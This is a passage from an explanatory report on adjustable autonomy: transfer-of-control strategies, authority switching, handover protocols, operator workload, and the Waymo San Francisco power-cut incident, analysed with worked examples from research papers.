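| d | The decision | Will the user be on time? | Finish the pass or break it off? |
| E | Everyone who could make the decision | The user or Friday | The ground operator or the software |

The agent can either hand decision d to somebody in E, usually with a time limit, or change one of the coordination constraints. Scerri and colleagues write the second kind of action as D. Examples are postponing the meeting by 15 minutes and asking the helicopter pilot to fly one extra circuit.

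A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of these actions that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. In H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. In ADH, the agent tries first, perhaps while its computer is busy with something more urgent. If it can't decide in time, it tells the team there will be a delay and then asks the human. It announces the delay first so that the others know they needn't hurry if the human is slow.

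### What a strategy is worth

To choose between strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each one:

EU(s) = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Here s is the strategy and t is the time of the decision. P(t) is the probability density of a decision at t by the person or agent then in control. EQ(t) is the expected quality of that decision, which accounts for how likely mistakes are and how bad they would be. W(t) is the harm to the team from waiting until t. It depends on the coordination constraints, since a late decision hurts only the members whose work depends on it.

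A D action moves the team further from its deadline. If the agent takes it at time Δ, it buys b minutes and costs k, then the value of a decision at a later time t becomes

EQ(t) − W(Δ) − [W(t − b) − W(Δ − b)] − k

The team has already paid W(Δ) for the wait so far. From then on, costs mount as slowly as they did b minutes earlier.

As an invented example, suppose the ground operator's decision about the pass has a value of 10 and the software's has a value of 6. The operator has a 60% chance of answering within 30 seconds. Waiting up to 30 seconds subtracts only 1, because the pilot can slow down a little. If the software keeps waiting after that, the total loss rises to 20 before the operator answers. An extra circuit by the helicopter subtracts 1 and gives the operator another 30 seconds on the original terms, with another 60% chance of an answer.

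| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides at once | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (10 − 20) | 1.4 |
| Ask for 30 seconds, then the software decides | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 | 7.4 |
| Ask, request a circuit, ask again, then the software decides | 0.6 × 9 + 0.24 × 7 + 0.16 × 3 | 7.56 |

In this case, asking the better decision-maker and waiting for an answer is the worst choice, far worse than never asking. Asking while keeping the option to take the decision back is better than either. The extra circuit adds very little benefit and is not worthwhile if its penalty exceeds 1.4.

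Scerri and colleagues' estimates for Friday show a similar pattern. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking the user and waiting scored −277, and asking the user and then taking the decision back scored 41.9. Postponing the meeting between those last two steps raised the score to 42.05. When the user was away from the department and slower to answer, postponing lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0. No single strategy did well in every situation, which explains why a fixed five-minute limit sometimes worked and sometimes failed badly.

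#### When to stop waiting

An agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the advantage of the human's judgement. Under this rule, if each extra minute of waiting does no more harm than the last, and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting forever, because it always faces the same choice as when it first asked.

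Scerri and colleagues mention that an agent may not know whether its user has read an email, but they assume a constant response rate in their main calculations. That assumption is doubtful, because a person who hasn't replied for several minutes may not have seen the question. Silence should usually lower the agent's estimate that a reply is coming. This probably matters when a ground operator is absorbed in a photograph.

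#### The cost of changing plans

Scerri and colleagues found that an agent asks for help most often when the penalty for changing the team's plan is moderate, though one might expect it to ask more as the penalty rises. They implemented Friday's choices as a Markov decision process, a model that finds the best action in each possible state by looking ahead at what may follow. The model had 2,800 states for each meeting. They varied the penalty for postponing and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user.

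When postponing is cheap, Friday can do it alone, because a mistake hardly matters. When postponing is very expensive, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't. In between, it is unsure, and the user's opinion is worth the interruption. If the helicopter has plenty of fuel, Survey 1's software could likewise request another circuit without consulting anyone, and if the helicopter is nearly out of fuel, the software should know not to. (The researchers counted states, some of which may seldom occur, so users wouldn't necessarily have received the most questions at a middling cost.)

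As keeping teammates waiting becomes more harmful, the number of questions again rises and then falls. The fall is more worrying here because Friday can't risk an unanswered question when delay would hurt the team most, so it decides by itself even if it is the worse decision-maker. A second person who can answer might fix this, but planning can't.

#### Decisions the agent may not take back

A strategy that ends with the agent deciding is acceptable only if the agent has the authority to decide. Survey 1's software may break off its pass, but it may not enter the airspace above the strip without permission. Electric Elves let users forbid an action in certain situations, such as any decision by the agent Friday alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. If the limits ruled out every action in a situation, Friday also had to avoid earlier actions that might lead to that situation.

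The wildfire team can therefore use only strategies that don't end in A for the airspace above the strip. Survey 1 could ask the ground operator, wait 30 seconds, and then ask the incident commander, while warning the pilot about the delay. If nobody answers, it stays outside the airspace. The team loses time, but Survey 1 can't bypass the team's most important permission just because nobody answered within 30 seconds.

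*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using transfer-of-control strategies for today's AI agents, provided the models also cover permissions, whether an action can be undone, and whether a human is available. Whether an action can be undone seems especially relevant to the last step of a strategy, since an agent that runs out of time can safely postpone a meeting but shouldn't cancel one.

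#### Evidence from the office

Ten people in the research group used the improved system from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. The system never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier version, though it sometimes asked a few minutes sooner than necessary.

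This evidence comes from several months of real use, which the later models lack. But the users included the researchers, there was no comparison group, and a late meeting is a mild harm. Users also adapted to the agent. Some preferred to arrive a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. A pilot who learned the timing of Survey 1's requests might also adapt, and the designers' estimates of how people respond would then be out of date.

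Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, extended the approach to a large number of drones and a few people. A small program carried each coordination decision around the group and either found a person to make it or made it itself. They reported only initial results.

### Planning for a disagreement

Electric Elves assumed that a human who answered would be right. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) dropped this assumption. In its simulated city, a human incident commander and six software agents, each running a fire engine, divide the engines among several fires. The commander sees the whole city but not the situation around each engine. In earlier simulations, following the human's advice had sometimes made the team do worse.

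RIAACT stands for Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time. It describes each team decision by one of seven states:

| | The agents | The human |
|---|---|---|
| Has the decision, hasn't made it yet | State 1 | State 2 |
| Has decided, and the other side agrees | State 3 | State 4 |
| Has decided, and the other side disagrees | State 5 | State 6 |

In the seventh state, the task is finished. The team moves between states by transferring the decision, deciding, resolving a disagreement or carrying the decision out. Each step takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team gets a reward only if it finishes before the deadline. The agents object to a human decision only if they expect it to reduce the team's results substantially. If they don't know enough to judge, the model counts them as agreeing.

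Because time is continuous in the model, the best action can change at any instant. Under one set of assumptions, a human who has the decision should keep it while more than 3.6 seconds remain, then pass it to the agents, which decide faster but less well. This threshold fits the assumption that a human takes about 3 seconds to decide.

#### How long to argue

Suppose the time needed to resolve a disagreement is normally distributed, with a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. RIAACT then recommends discussing the agents' decision only if at least 14.8 seconds remain.

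The caution comes from the deadline. In the researchers' example, a decision by the agents saves 6 buildings if the human agrees with it and 5 if not, but none if the team is still talking when time runs out. A discussion therefore needs more than a 5/6 chance (about 83%) of finishing in time. If discussion time follows Normal(9,5), the chance of finishing within 14.8 seconds is about 88%, and the team then needs a moment to carry out the decision.

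A team could take more risks if it agreed beforehand when to stop talking. With 8.7 seconds left, it might discuss the matter for 5 seconds and then carry out the original decision with 3.7 seconds left. The discussion would have only about a 21% chance of finishing in 5 seconds. (This figure includes the roughly 4% of the Normal(9,5) distribution that falls below zero, which is impossible for a length of time.) But the team would still have time to act, whereas a team that couldn't interrupt its discussion would have about a 52% chance of still talking at the deadline.

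Resolving the disagreement also helps only if the objection was good, and RIAACT includes a probability for this. Suppose a good objection would save 1.5 extra buildings and half of all objections are good. A discussion with a 21% chance of finishing is then worth 0.5 × 0.21 × 1.5, or about 0.16 buildings, before subtracting anything for the delay. If only one objection in ten were good, the discussion would be worth about 0.03 buildings, and doing what the human said immediately might be better.

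#### The simulated fires

The researchers tested RIAACT in the disaster simulator with six agents and a simulated human, using 50 runs per condition. The human had made a decision that the agents objected to, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires would spread out of control. The researchers compared RIAACT with two fixed rules, always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it.

Half of the objections were good, and the researchers tried five distributions for the length of a discussion. RIAACT saved more buildings on average than either fixed rule, but its advantage shrank as discussions got longer because fewer could finish in time. The researchers report a statistically significant advantage even for Normal(12,2). This result needs some caution, because such a discussion has only about a 5% chance of finishing within 8.7 seconds, which leaves very little room for RIAACT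 to do better than accepting the human's decision.

Always accepting the human's decision could do better than RIAACT if the agents' objections are often wrong or the model underestimates how long people argue. In either case, the team spends its last seconds on discussions that leave it worse off.

The simulated human is the main weakness. RIAACT represents a discussion as a duration and a chance of success, and the researchers deliberately left open how the two sides would conduct it. A real commander might get annoyed, or stop reading objections after the third bad one. As in Toulouse, a person under stress might not notice the disagreement. Nobody has measured how long these discussions take with real commanders.

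### Switching as part of the system

Scerri and colleagues treat a transfer of authority as something an agent plans around a decision. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead includes it in the equations of motion. In its model, Flip-Team, the state at each time step includes the vehicle's position and speed, and a variable that records whether the human or the machine has sole control. Both act to minimise the same total cost, which includes the cost of switching.

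When the human has control, the machine gets it only if both sides act, the human to give it up and the machine to take it. When the machine has control, the rules are less symmetrical, because the human may override it. Let h be the cost of the human's attempt to take over, such as the effort of reorienting, and a the cost of the machine's request to hand over. Let G be how much more the rest of the task would cost under the machine than under the human. Finally, let p be the human's override propensity, meaning how likely the human is to go through with an override when the machine hasn't asked for one. Compared with the human already being in control, the four possibilities cost:

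| Human | Machine | Who has control next | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | Machine | G |
| Does nothing | Asks to hand over | Machine | G + a |
| Takes over | Does nothing | Human with probability p, otherwise the machine | (1 − p)G + h |
| Takes over | Asks to hand over | Human | h + a |

An override is better than leaving the machine in control if G is at least h/p. It is better than an agreed handover if G is at most a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

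p ≥ h/(h + a)

Below this critical threshold, a lone override never makes sense, and either the machine should keep control or both sides should agree on a handover. If taking over has a much larger downside for the human than asking has for the machine, the team can rely on overrides only when the human is very likely to act.

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If p is 0.7, an override is best when G is between about 0.43 and 0.67. If p is 0.3, G would have to be both above 1 and below 0.29, which is impossible.

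The switching rule printed in the paper appears to omit the comparison between an agreed handover and doing nothing. With p = 0.3 and G = 0.8, the rule leaves the machine in control at a cost of 0.8, although an agreed handover would cost only 0.5. This omission does not affect the threshold.

#### The quadrotor test

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to descend to a set altitude. The simulated human controlled it more quickly than the machine did, but at a higher cost. Override propensity was 0.3 at the start of the descent, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

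| Who controls the quadrotor | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always the human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always the machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| The human whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's and 11% lower than the machine's. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which don't match its results.

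The method in the last row, calling the human when things go wrong, did worst, though many designers would try it first. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches. That can't be the whole explanation, since the method switched only about half as often as Flip-Team. It may have switched at the wrong moments, for example by calling the human when the human was unlikely to respond.

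The task lasts 3 seconds, in 30 steps of a tenth of a second, so the simulated human goes from inattentive to attentive in less than a second and loses interest about a second later, which no real operator does. The paper also describes the human as repeatedly trying to override from the start, when p is 0.3, although the threshold of 0.6 should rule this out. The test therefore shows that planned switching can beat fixed control in a small worked problem, but it gives little indication of how large the gain would be in a real one.

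#### An operator who won't act, or can't

*Flip-Team*, a companion paper by the same researchers (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), uses the same equations but defines p differently, as the chance that an override attempt succeeds. That chance may depend on the delay in the interface or on software that arbitrates between commands. The remedy changes with the definition, because an alarm may help an operator who isn't paying attention but won't help one who has already pressed the button and is waiting for a slow connection.

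In one of its examples, the threshold is 0.636, but overrides become worthwhile only at about 0.68, because the cost difference also has to fall in the right range. In another, a car has to stay in its lane at 15 metres per second. Planned switching reduces a bound on the worst-case cost by almost 19% compared with constant machine control, but by only a little over 1% compared with constant human control. Most of the benefit comes from letting the human, who is the better driver, drive.

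Both versions need a value for p. Banik and Hovakimyan (the quadrotor paper) propose looking at the moments when the machine has control and isn't asking for help, and estimating p as the share of them in which the human overrides. An operator who watches closely and correctly leaves alone a machine that is performing well would get a very low p. The system might then treat the operator as unlikely to step in, and start sending alerts to someone who was already paying attention. Counting only the moments when an override was needed would be more informative, but somebody would have to identify them.

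Neither paper reports trials with people. Both list them as future work.

### Switching or blending

The alternative to passing control back and forth is to combine the two commands. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes continuous blending as a common way to do this, in which the system mixes the user's command with the robot's according to what it thinks the user intends. In the simplest form,

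command = (1 − λ) × human's command + λ × machine's command

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the human has full control, and with λ = 1 the machine does.

Blending a person's commands with a robot's works well when both serve roughly the same goal. If a person steers a robot arm towards a cup and the robot nudges it a few degrees to line up the grip, averaging their commands produces a better grip. Neither has to hand over control, and the person never has to work out what is happening.

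Blending the operator's command with the software's works badly when both commands are good but their average is bad. Suppose the helicopter is straight ahead of Survey 1, and the operator commands a 40-degree turn to the left while the software commands a 40-degree turn to the right. Either turn would avoid the helicopter, but with equal weights (λ = 0.5) they cancel out and Survey 1 keeps flying straight toward it.

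Banik and Hovakimyan also object that blending ties up the operator, because it needs a human command at every time step, and that it depends on the machine inferring the human's intention correctly. Their own approach lets the operator do something else until an override is needed. However, the operator may then have to take over suddenly, with little idea of the situation, and a single cost h represents this only crudely. Blending avoids the sudden takeover but makes it harder to establish afterwards who caused a manoeuvre, because the operator and the machine both contributed to it.

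Switching also helps a mixed team because teammates can know who has control. If the helicopter pilot wants Survey 1 to move, it helps to have one person or program to ask. A team that switches authority between members can still blend control within one member's authority, for example when software smooths an operator's steering.

### The handover itself

The models treat a transfer as a single event with a cost. In practice, it consists of several messages, and any of them can go missing. Suppose the ground operator has too much to do and wants the helicopter pilot to direct Survey 1 through the tablet until the drop is over. The team could proceed like this:

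| Step | What happens | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The operator offers the pilot Survey 1's route until the drop is over. The offer expires after 5 seconds. | The operator keeps the route. |
| Acceptance | The pilot presses a button. Survey 1's software receives the acceptance and obeys only the tablet from then on. | The software ignores a late acceptance, and the tablet still shows the operator in control. |
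| Confirmation | Survey 1 tells the pilot, the operator, the incident commander and Survey 2 who now has control. | Survey 1 repeats the message until each of them acknowledges it. |

The operator has to keep control until the pilot's acceptance arrives. If the operator gave up control when sending the offer, and the pilot was busy with the drop, nobody would be directing Survey 1. If the pilot could take control as soon as the offer arrived, both might send commands at once.

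Survey 1's software should keep the only record of who has control, because it carries out the commands. Otherwise, if the message accepting a handover is lost, the pilot's tablet and the operator's screen could show different controllers. More messages between the two people can't completely solve this, because whoever sends the last one never knows whether it arrived. With a single record, if the operator misses the confirmation and sends another command, the software refuses it and replies that the pilot now has control.

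People easily forget to confirm a transfer to the rest of the team, because the transfer works without it. But if the incident commander doesn't know that the pilot has Survey 1, the commander will ask the operator to move it and lose several seconds. In RIAACT, the agent that plans the transfers sends the plan to the whole team beforehand. When one agent notices a disagreement, the team commits jointly to resolving it, and any agent that finds it has been resolved or can't be resolved tells the others. Schurr and colleagues point out that this joint commitment also prevents two agents from starting separate discussions about the same problem.

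Handing control from a machine to a human is harder. In Flip-Team, the machine stays in control if the human doesn't respond to its offer. This is sensible if the human would only have done a little better, but it isn't enough if the machine made the offer because it can no longer do the task, for example because its camera has failed. The offer should then come with a fallback that doesn't depend on an answer, such as flying to the holding area. The same fallback could cover a failed connection, at least until the team has a plan for working without the connection.

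Acceptance should also require the new controller to do something, since a change on the screen wasn't enough for most of the Toulouse participants. A colour change on the display can at most offer control. Pressing a button is better evidence of acceptance, but a busy pilot may press it without looking at where Survey 1 is heading. The pilot could instead accept by choosing Survey 1's next waypoint on the tablet, which is difficult to do without looking at the map.

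None of the studies behind these models tested a handover like this with operators of real vehicles. They don't establish how long a pilot takes to accept, how often people accept without understanding the situation, or whether teammates notice the confirmation. Suppose the offer takes 2 seconds, the acceptance 3 and the confirmation 2. If the team starts when the helicopter and Survey 1 are 1,100 metres apart and closing at 60 metres per second, they will be 1,100 − 7 × 60 = 680 metres apart when the handover ends, leaving the pilot 3 seconds before they reach the 500-metre limit. It would be much safer to hand over Survey 1 while the helicopter is filling up at the lake.

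## How many machines one operator can supervise

An overloaded operator can hand over a machine only if somebody else has attention to spare. That may be rare, because much of the appeal of uncrewed vehicles is that one person can supervise several. The number one person can supervise depends on how long each machine can work alone and how much of the operator's time it takes when it can't.

### Neglect time and interaction time

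Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it going again. Fan-out, the number of machines one operator can keep working effectively, is roughly

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose the wildfire team buys more survey aircraft. Each can work for 120 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and each instruction takes the ground operator 20 seconds. While one aircraft works alone, the operator has time to instruct 120/20 = 6 others, so the fan-out is 7. If the operator also has to wait 10 seconds each time for the aircraft's pictures to load, each interaction takes 30 seconds and the fan-out drops to 120/30 + 1 = 5.

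Neglect time depends on the situation as well as the machine. When the helicopter is 10 seconds from the 500-metre limit, Survey 1 may need attention within those 10 seconds. The formula then gives 10/20 + 1 = 1.5, so the operator can supervise one such aircraft but not two. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the number of robots one operator can supervise varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that a universal limit is impractical.

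### When all the machines ask at once

The formula assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If all seven aircraft need attention at once, the last one waits 6 × 20 = 120 seconds before the operator looks at it.

Ordinary variation in working and interaction times is enough to make aircraft wait. If both times follow exponential distributions with the same averages, as in a standard queueing model, an aircraft waits about 32 seconds on average, even though the operator is idle 19% of the time. A manager who saw that idle time might wrongly conclude that the operator could supervise an eighth aircraft.

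Requests for attention are much more likely to overload the operator when they share a cause. If seven aircraft each need attention for 20 of every 140 seconds, independently of one another, the probability that all seven need it at a given moment is (1/7)⁷, or about 1 in 820,000. But if smoke blinds every camera on the ridge, all seven will need attention at once, and this is as likely as the smoke itself.

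Such an event may barely change the average number of requests per week. A team that staffs for the average can therefore do well for months and then fail on the day the fire is worst, when late answers are also likely to do the most harm.

### One person and a hundred robots

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker studied a much larger team in the field, a swarm of ground robots and small multi-rotor drones. The swarm was part of OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, and the exercises took place at military urban training sites. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the engineers intended their software to let one operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles.

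Adams explains in engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024) that the operator, called the swarm commander, chose a "play" for the swarm to carry out and could make small adjustments to it. The commander didn't steer the vehicles. Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, the researchers also estimated workload from physiological measurements.

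IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in one particularly hard experiment that lasted several days. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that the workload estimates frequently crossed the overload threshold, but for just a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions. Both statements can be true if the exercise was long enough. For example, ten three-minute overloads make up 3% of about 17 hours.

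One person can manage so many vehicles partly because a play lets a single interaction serve a whole group. If each order took 20 seconds and kept 15 vehicles busy for 120 seconds, a commander could supervise seven plays covering 105 vehicles. This works less well when one robot needs individual attention, and Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still want access to single robots, for instance to diagnose a fault.

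The result shows that a trained commander with this software can run such missions without being overloaded for long, but not that the commander noticed everything that mattered, since a person can feel comfortable while missing a problem. The 3% is also an average, and a few minutes of overload could do serious harm if they came when a vehicle needed an urgent decision. The swarm was entirely uncrewed, so the study provides little evidence about a commander who must also keep a hundred robots away from a crewed helicopter.

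### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to California's utilities regulator.

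Traffic signals began to fail around noon, but Waymo noticed no serious trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its account of a March 2026 hearing that workers had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

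Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). So the cars could usually handle a dark signal, and the backlog came from the minority that asked for help at about the same time.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on everyone else. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. The calls averaged 5 minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The power cut had overloaded both the hotline and the remote workers who answered the cars' requests for help.

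The backlog doesn't explain everything, since firefighters had to move a Waymo car out of their way at the substation soon after 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge. SFMTA also warns that the cars' effect on the city is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

#### What the remote workers could decide

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's operators answer questions from the cars, don't watch any car continuously, and can only give advice, which the car may reject. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) says that a car usually resolves its question before anyone answers.

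At some dark intersections, however, the cars waited until a remote worker replied, so the worker's advice became almost a form of permission. A car would cross only if the worker said "yes" and the software also judged the crossing safe.

Waymo introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment and says it worked in smaller outages, but the fleet then grew. In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 829 cars requested confirmation at once and each of the 70 workers took 20 seconds per answer, the last cars would wait 220 seconds. This is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem, because the real requests didn't all come at once and the staff also had other cities to serve.

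#### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and should reduce the number of requests they send to staff. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. At the March hearing, the company said it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most important problems first. None of these accounts includes a measured effect. The company declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote workers to cars in operation, or when it would increase its capacity.

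SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. This makes sense given how the confirmation rule failed. A plan that works for 50 cars may not work for 800, even if each car's software is the same or better.

### Approval before, or a veto after

Waymo's confirmation rule put the remote worker in the loop by requiring their approval. A veto puts the operator on the loop instead, and generally lets one operator supervise more machines because they don't have to spend time on each correct action. But a veto protects people only if the operator is watching and can object before the harm is done.

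Let e be the probability that a planned action is wrong and H the harm it would do. Let a be the probability that the operator stops a wrong action under approval, and v the probability of stopping it in time under a veto. If D is the cost of waiting for approval, then approval is better when

e × H × (a − v) > D

Suppose 1 action in 100 is wrong, H = 1,000, and the operator would stop 90% of wrong actions under approval but only 50% under a veto. Approval prevents 0.01 × 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4 more units of harm per action than a veto. That is worthwhile if the wait causes a loss of 1, but not if a backlog raises the loss to 15. The backlog may also make the operator rush, which lowers a and makes approval even less useful.

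The formula leaves out correct actions that an operator stops by mistake, but it shows why a team may need both arrangements. For a missile launch, H is so large that a long wait is usually acceptable. For a car about to cross an intersection at walking pace, waiting may do more harm than the occasional error.

Removing a request for approval doesn't automatically give the operator a veto. Waymo's remote workers don't watch the cars continuously, so if a car in a blacked-out region no longer requests approval, nobody is in a position to object. Letting the car decide may well be the right choice at a dark traffic signal, but calling this human supervision would be misleading.

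A third option is for the vehicle to ask for approval with a time limit and a plan for what to do if nobody answers, as in the strategies for taking a decision back from a silent operator. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that if a request goes unanswered, its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A taxi at the front of a queue has no equally harmless option, because it blocks the ambulance by standing still.

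### Automation bias and late responses

Approval is useful only if the operator checks the recommendation. Automation bias can make a person accept a wrong recommendation, which is a particular danger when the machine needs approval to act. It can also make a person overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, which is a particular danger when the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it.

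An operator who answers a request every 20 seconds handles 180 an hour. If 1% of the requests are wrong, the operator has fewer than two an hour to reject. After a long run of correct requests, the operator may start to glance at each one for 5 seconds rather than examine it for 20. The fan-out formula then gives 120/5 + 1 = 25 machines instead of 120/20 + 1 = 7. The result is the same whether the operator became faster because of a better display or because they stopped checking.

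A machine can also rely too readily on a person. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still extended, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody crashed, and five other vehicles also passed the bus, but consulting a human had made the outcome worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the case casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars will ignore dangerous advice.

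#### Experiments on missed problems

People miss conflicts even with a single machine, as they did in the Toulouse and flight simulator experiments. The slower half of the simulator pilots took at least 18 seconds to respond when the autopilot disconnected. If an operator needed 18 seconds to grasp each situation before a 20-second interaction, the fan-out would fall from 7 to 120/38 + 1, or about 4.

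Hunt and colleagues varied the number of machines, which neither of the experiments above did. Their two online studies had 34 participants in total. Participants watched 7-second clips of a simulated swarm with drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants then had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

The size of the previous swarm affected workload ratings. When the swarm had just grown by two or four drones, participants generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when its size hadn't changed. When the swarm had just shrunk by that much, they tended to rate their workload the same or higher, as if they still felt some of the earlier effort. With changes of eight drones or more, this pattern faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

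Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change "resets" the operator, and that designers could use this to clear lingering workload. The evidence for this is weak. They predicted that larger jumps would shift workload further from the baseline, but the shifts became smaller, and they still count the hypothesis as supported. The drop in accuracy after large increases seems more useful, because it suggests that an operator who suddenly takes over eight drones from a colleague may miss things at first. But counting coloured dots in a short clip is very different from running a mission, and the paper reports no significance tests.

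### When authority is only nominal

An operator's authority is nominal if they have the right to say no but the outcome would almost always be the same without them. The simplest reason is lack of time. If seven aircraft need help and one is 10 seconds from a collision, an operator who gets to it after 120 seconds has no real authority over it, however good their judgement, though they may still be blamed.

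It is harder to detect when an operator isn't really checking requests. Suppose two operators each approve 98% of correct requests. One also approves 95% of the faulty ones and so adds almost nothing, while the other approves only 10% of them and is an excellent safeguard. But if 1% of all requests are faulty, their overall approval rates are 97.97% and 97.12%, a difference a supervisor could easily miss.

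A company can distinguish an operator who checks requests from one who approves them without checking by giving both some requests it knows are faulty, for example in a simulator, and counting how many each rejects. The requests should arrive at the rate of a very busy day, because an operator who checks carefully at ten requests an hour may not do so at 180. Waymo says it measures its remote workers' correctness as well as their speed. It is right to measure both, since measuring speed alone would reward people for not checking.

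Outsiders can't easily assess how many cars one remote worker can supervise. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote workers intervene, and all refused to say. Waymo told the senator that requests for help per mile have fallen considerably as its software improved, and that the number is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. Both claims may be true, but the number would still help a regulator judge whether the workers have time to think about their answers.

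### Ways to reduce the load

When many machines request help for the same reason, they may all need the same answer. If smoke blinds seven survey aircraft, the ground operator could send one order, "climb above the smoke", in 20 seconds instead of answering seven requests in 140. Waymo's marking of blacked-out regions works similarly. But one wrong answer then affects every machine at once.

A company can also run fewer machines when its staff are busy. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote workers are and will reduce the number of available taxis, call in more staff or move work to another centre if needed. Reducing the number of taxis limits future requests but doesn't help the cars already waiting.

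#### Interrupting one boat without stopping the rest

Farinelli, Marchi and colleagues (2015), in *A Mechanism for Smoothly Handling Human Interrupts in Team Oriented Plans*, measured the effect of another remedy in a simulation of robotic boats. The boats divide up a list of places on a lake and take water measurements at each. Without the remedy, if one boat needs a new battery, the operator has to abort the whole team's plan, send that boat to recharge, then start a new plan and re-enter all the remaining places. The other boats sit idle meanwhile.

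Farinelli and colleagues handle interruptions by building them into the plan, which they represent as a Petri net with a token for each boat. When the operator interrupts one boat so it can recharge, its token moves to a side branch and then returns to the stage it left, while the other boats carry on. A general interrupt moves all the tokens at once, for example to send every boat to a safe place when a crewed vessel approaches.

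| Event | Reduction in mission time | Reduction in operator actions |
|---|---|---|
| One boat needs a battery | 6% to 48% | 64% to 80% |
| All boats must clear the area | No significant difference | 16% to 68% |

The often-quoted figures of 48% and 80% are the best results, and both come from the set-up with three boats, 30 places and the slower battery change. A general alarm saves no significant time because all the boats have to stop anyway.

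No people took part in the test. The simulated operator always chose the right interrupt and the right boat, and the researchers counted clicks rather than decision time. The comparison also somewhat favors the new method, because a real operator might have given the idle boats a new plan while they waited, though this would have taken even more clicks. Still, the main idea seems sound. If stopping one machine disrupts the whole team, operators have a reason not to use their authority even when they should.

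#### Adding operators

More operators can share the work, but how they divide it affects how well they cope with a surge. In *Barriers to Robust and Effective Human-Agent Teamwork*, Gao and Cummings (2014) analysed an experiment with ten teams of three operators directing simulated uncrewed vehicles. Each team had to send one vehicle to identify each new contact on a map, then another to destroy it or deliver aid. In specialised teams, each operator controlled all the vehicles of one type, while in the other arrangement each had one vehicle of every type and could handle any task.

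Specialised teams were faster overall and did better when a new contact appeared every 30 seconds, but teams of generalists did better when contacts arrived in two bursts. This is consistent with the power cut, where a surge of one kind of request would overwhelm the specialist responsible for it while colleagues had little to do.

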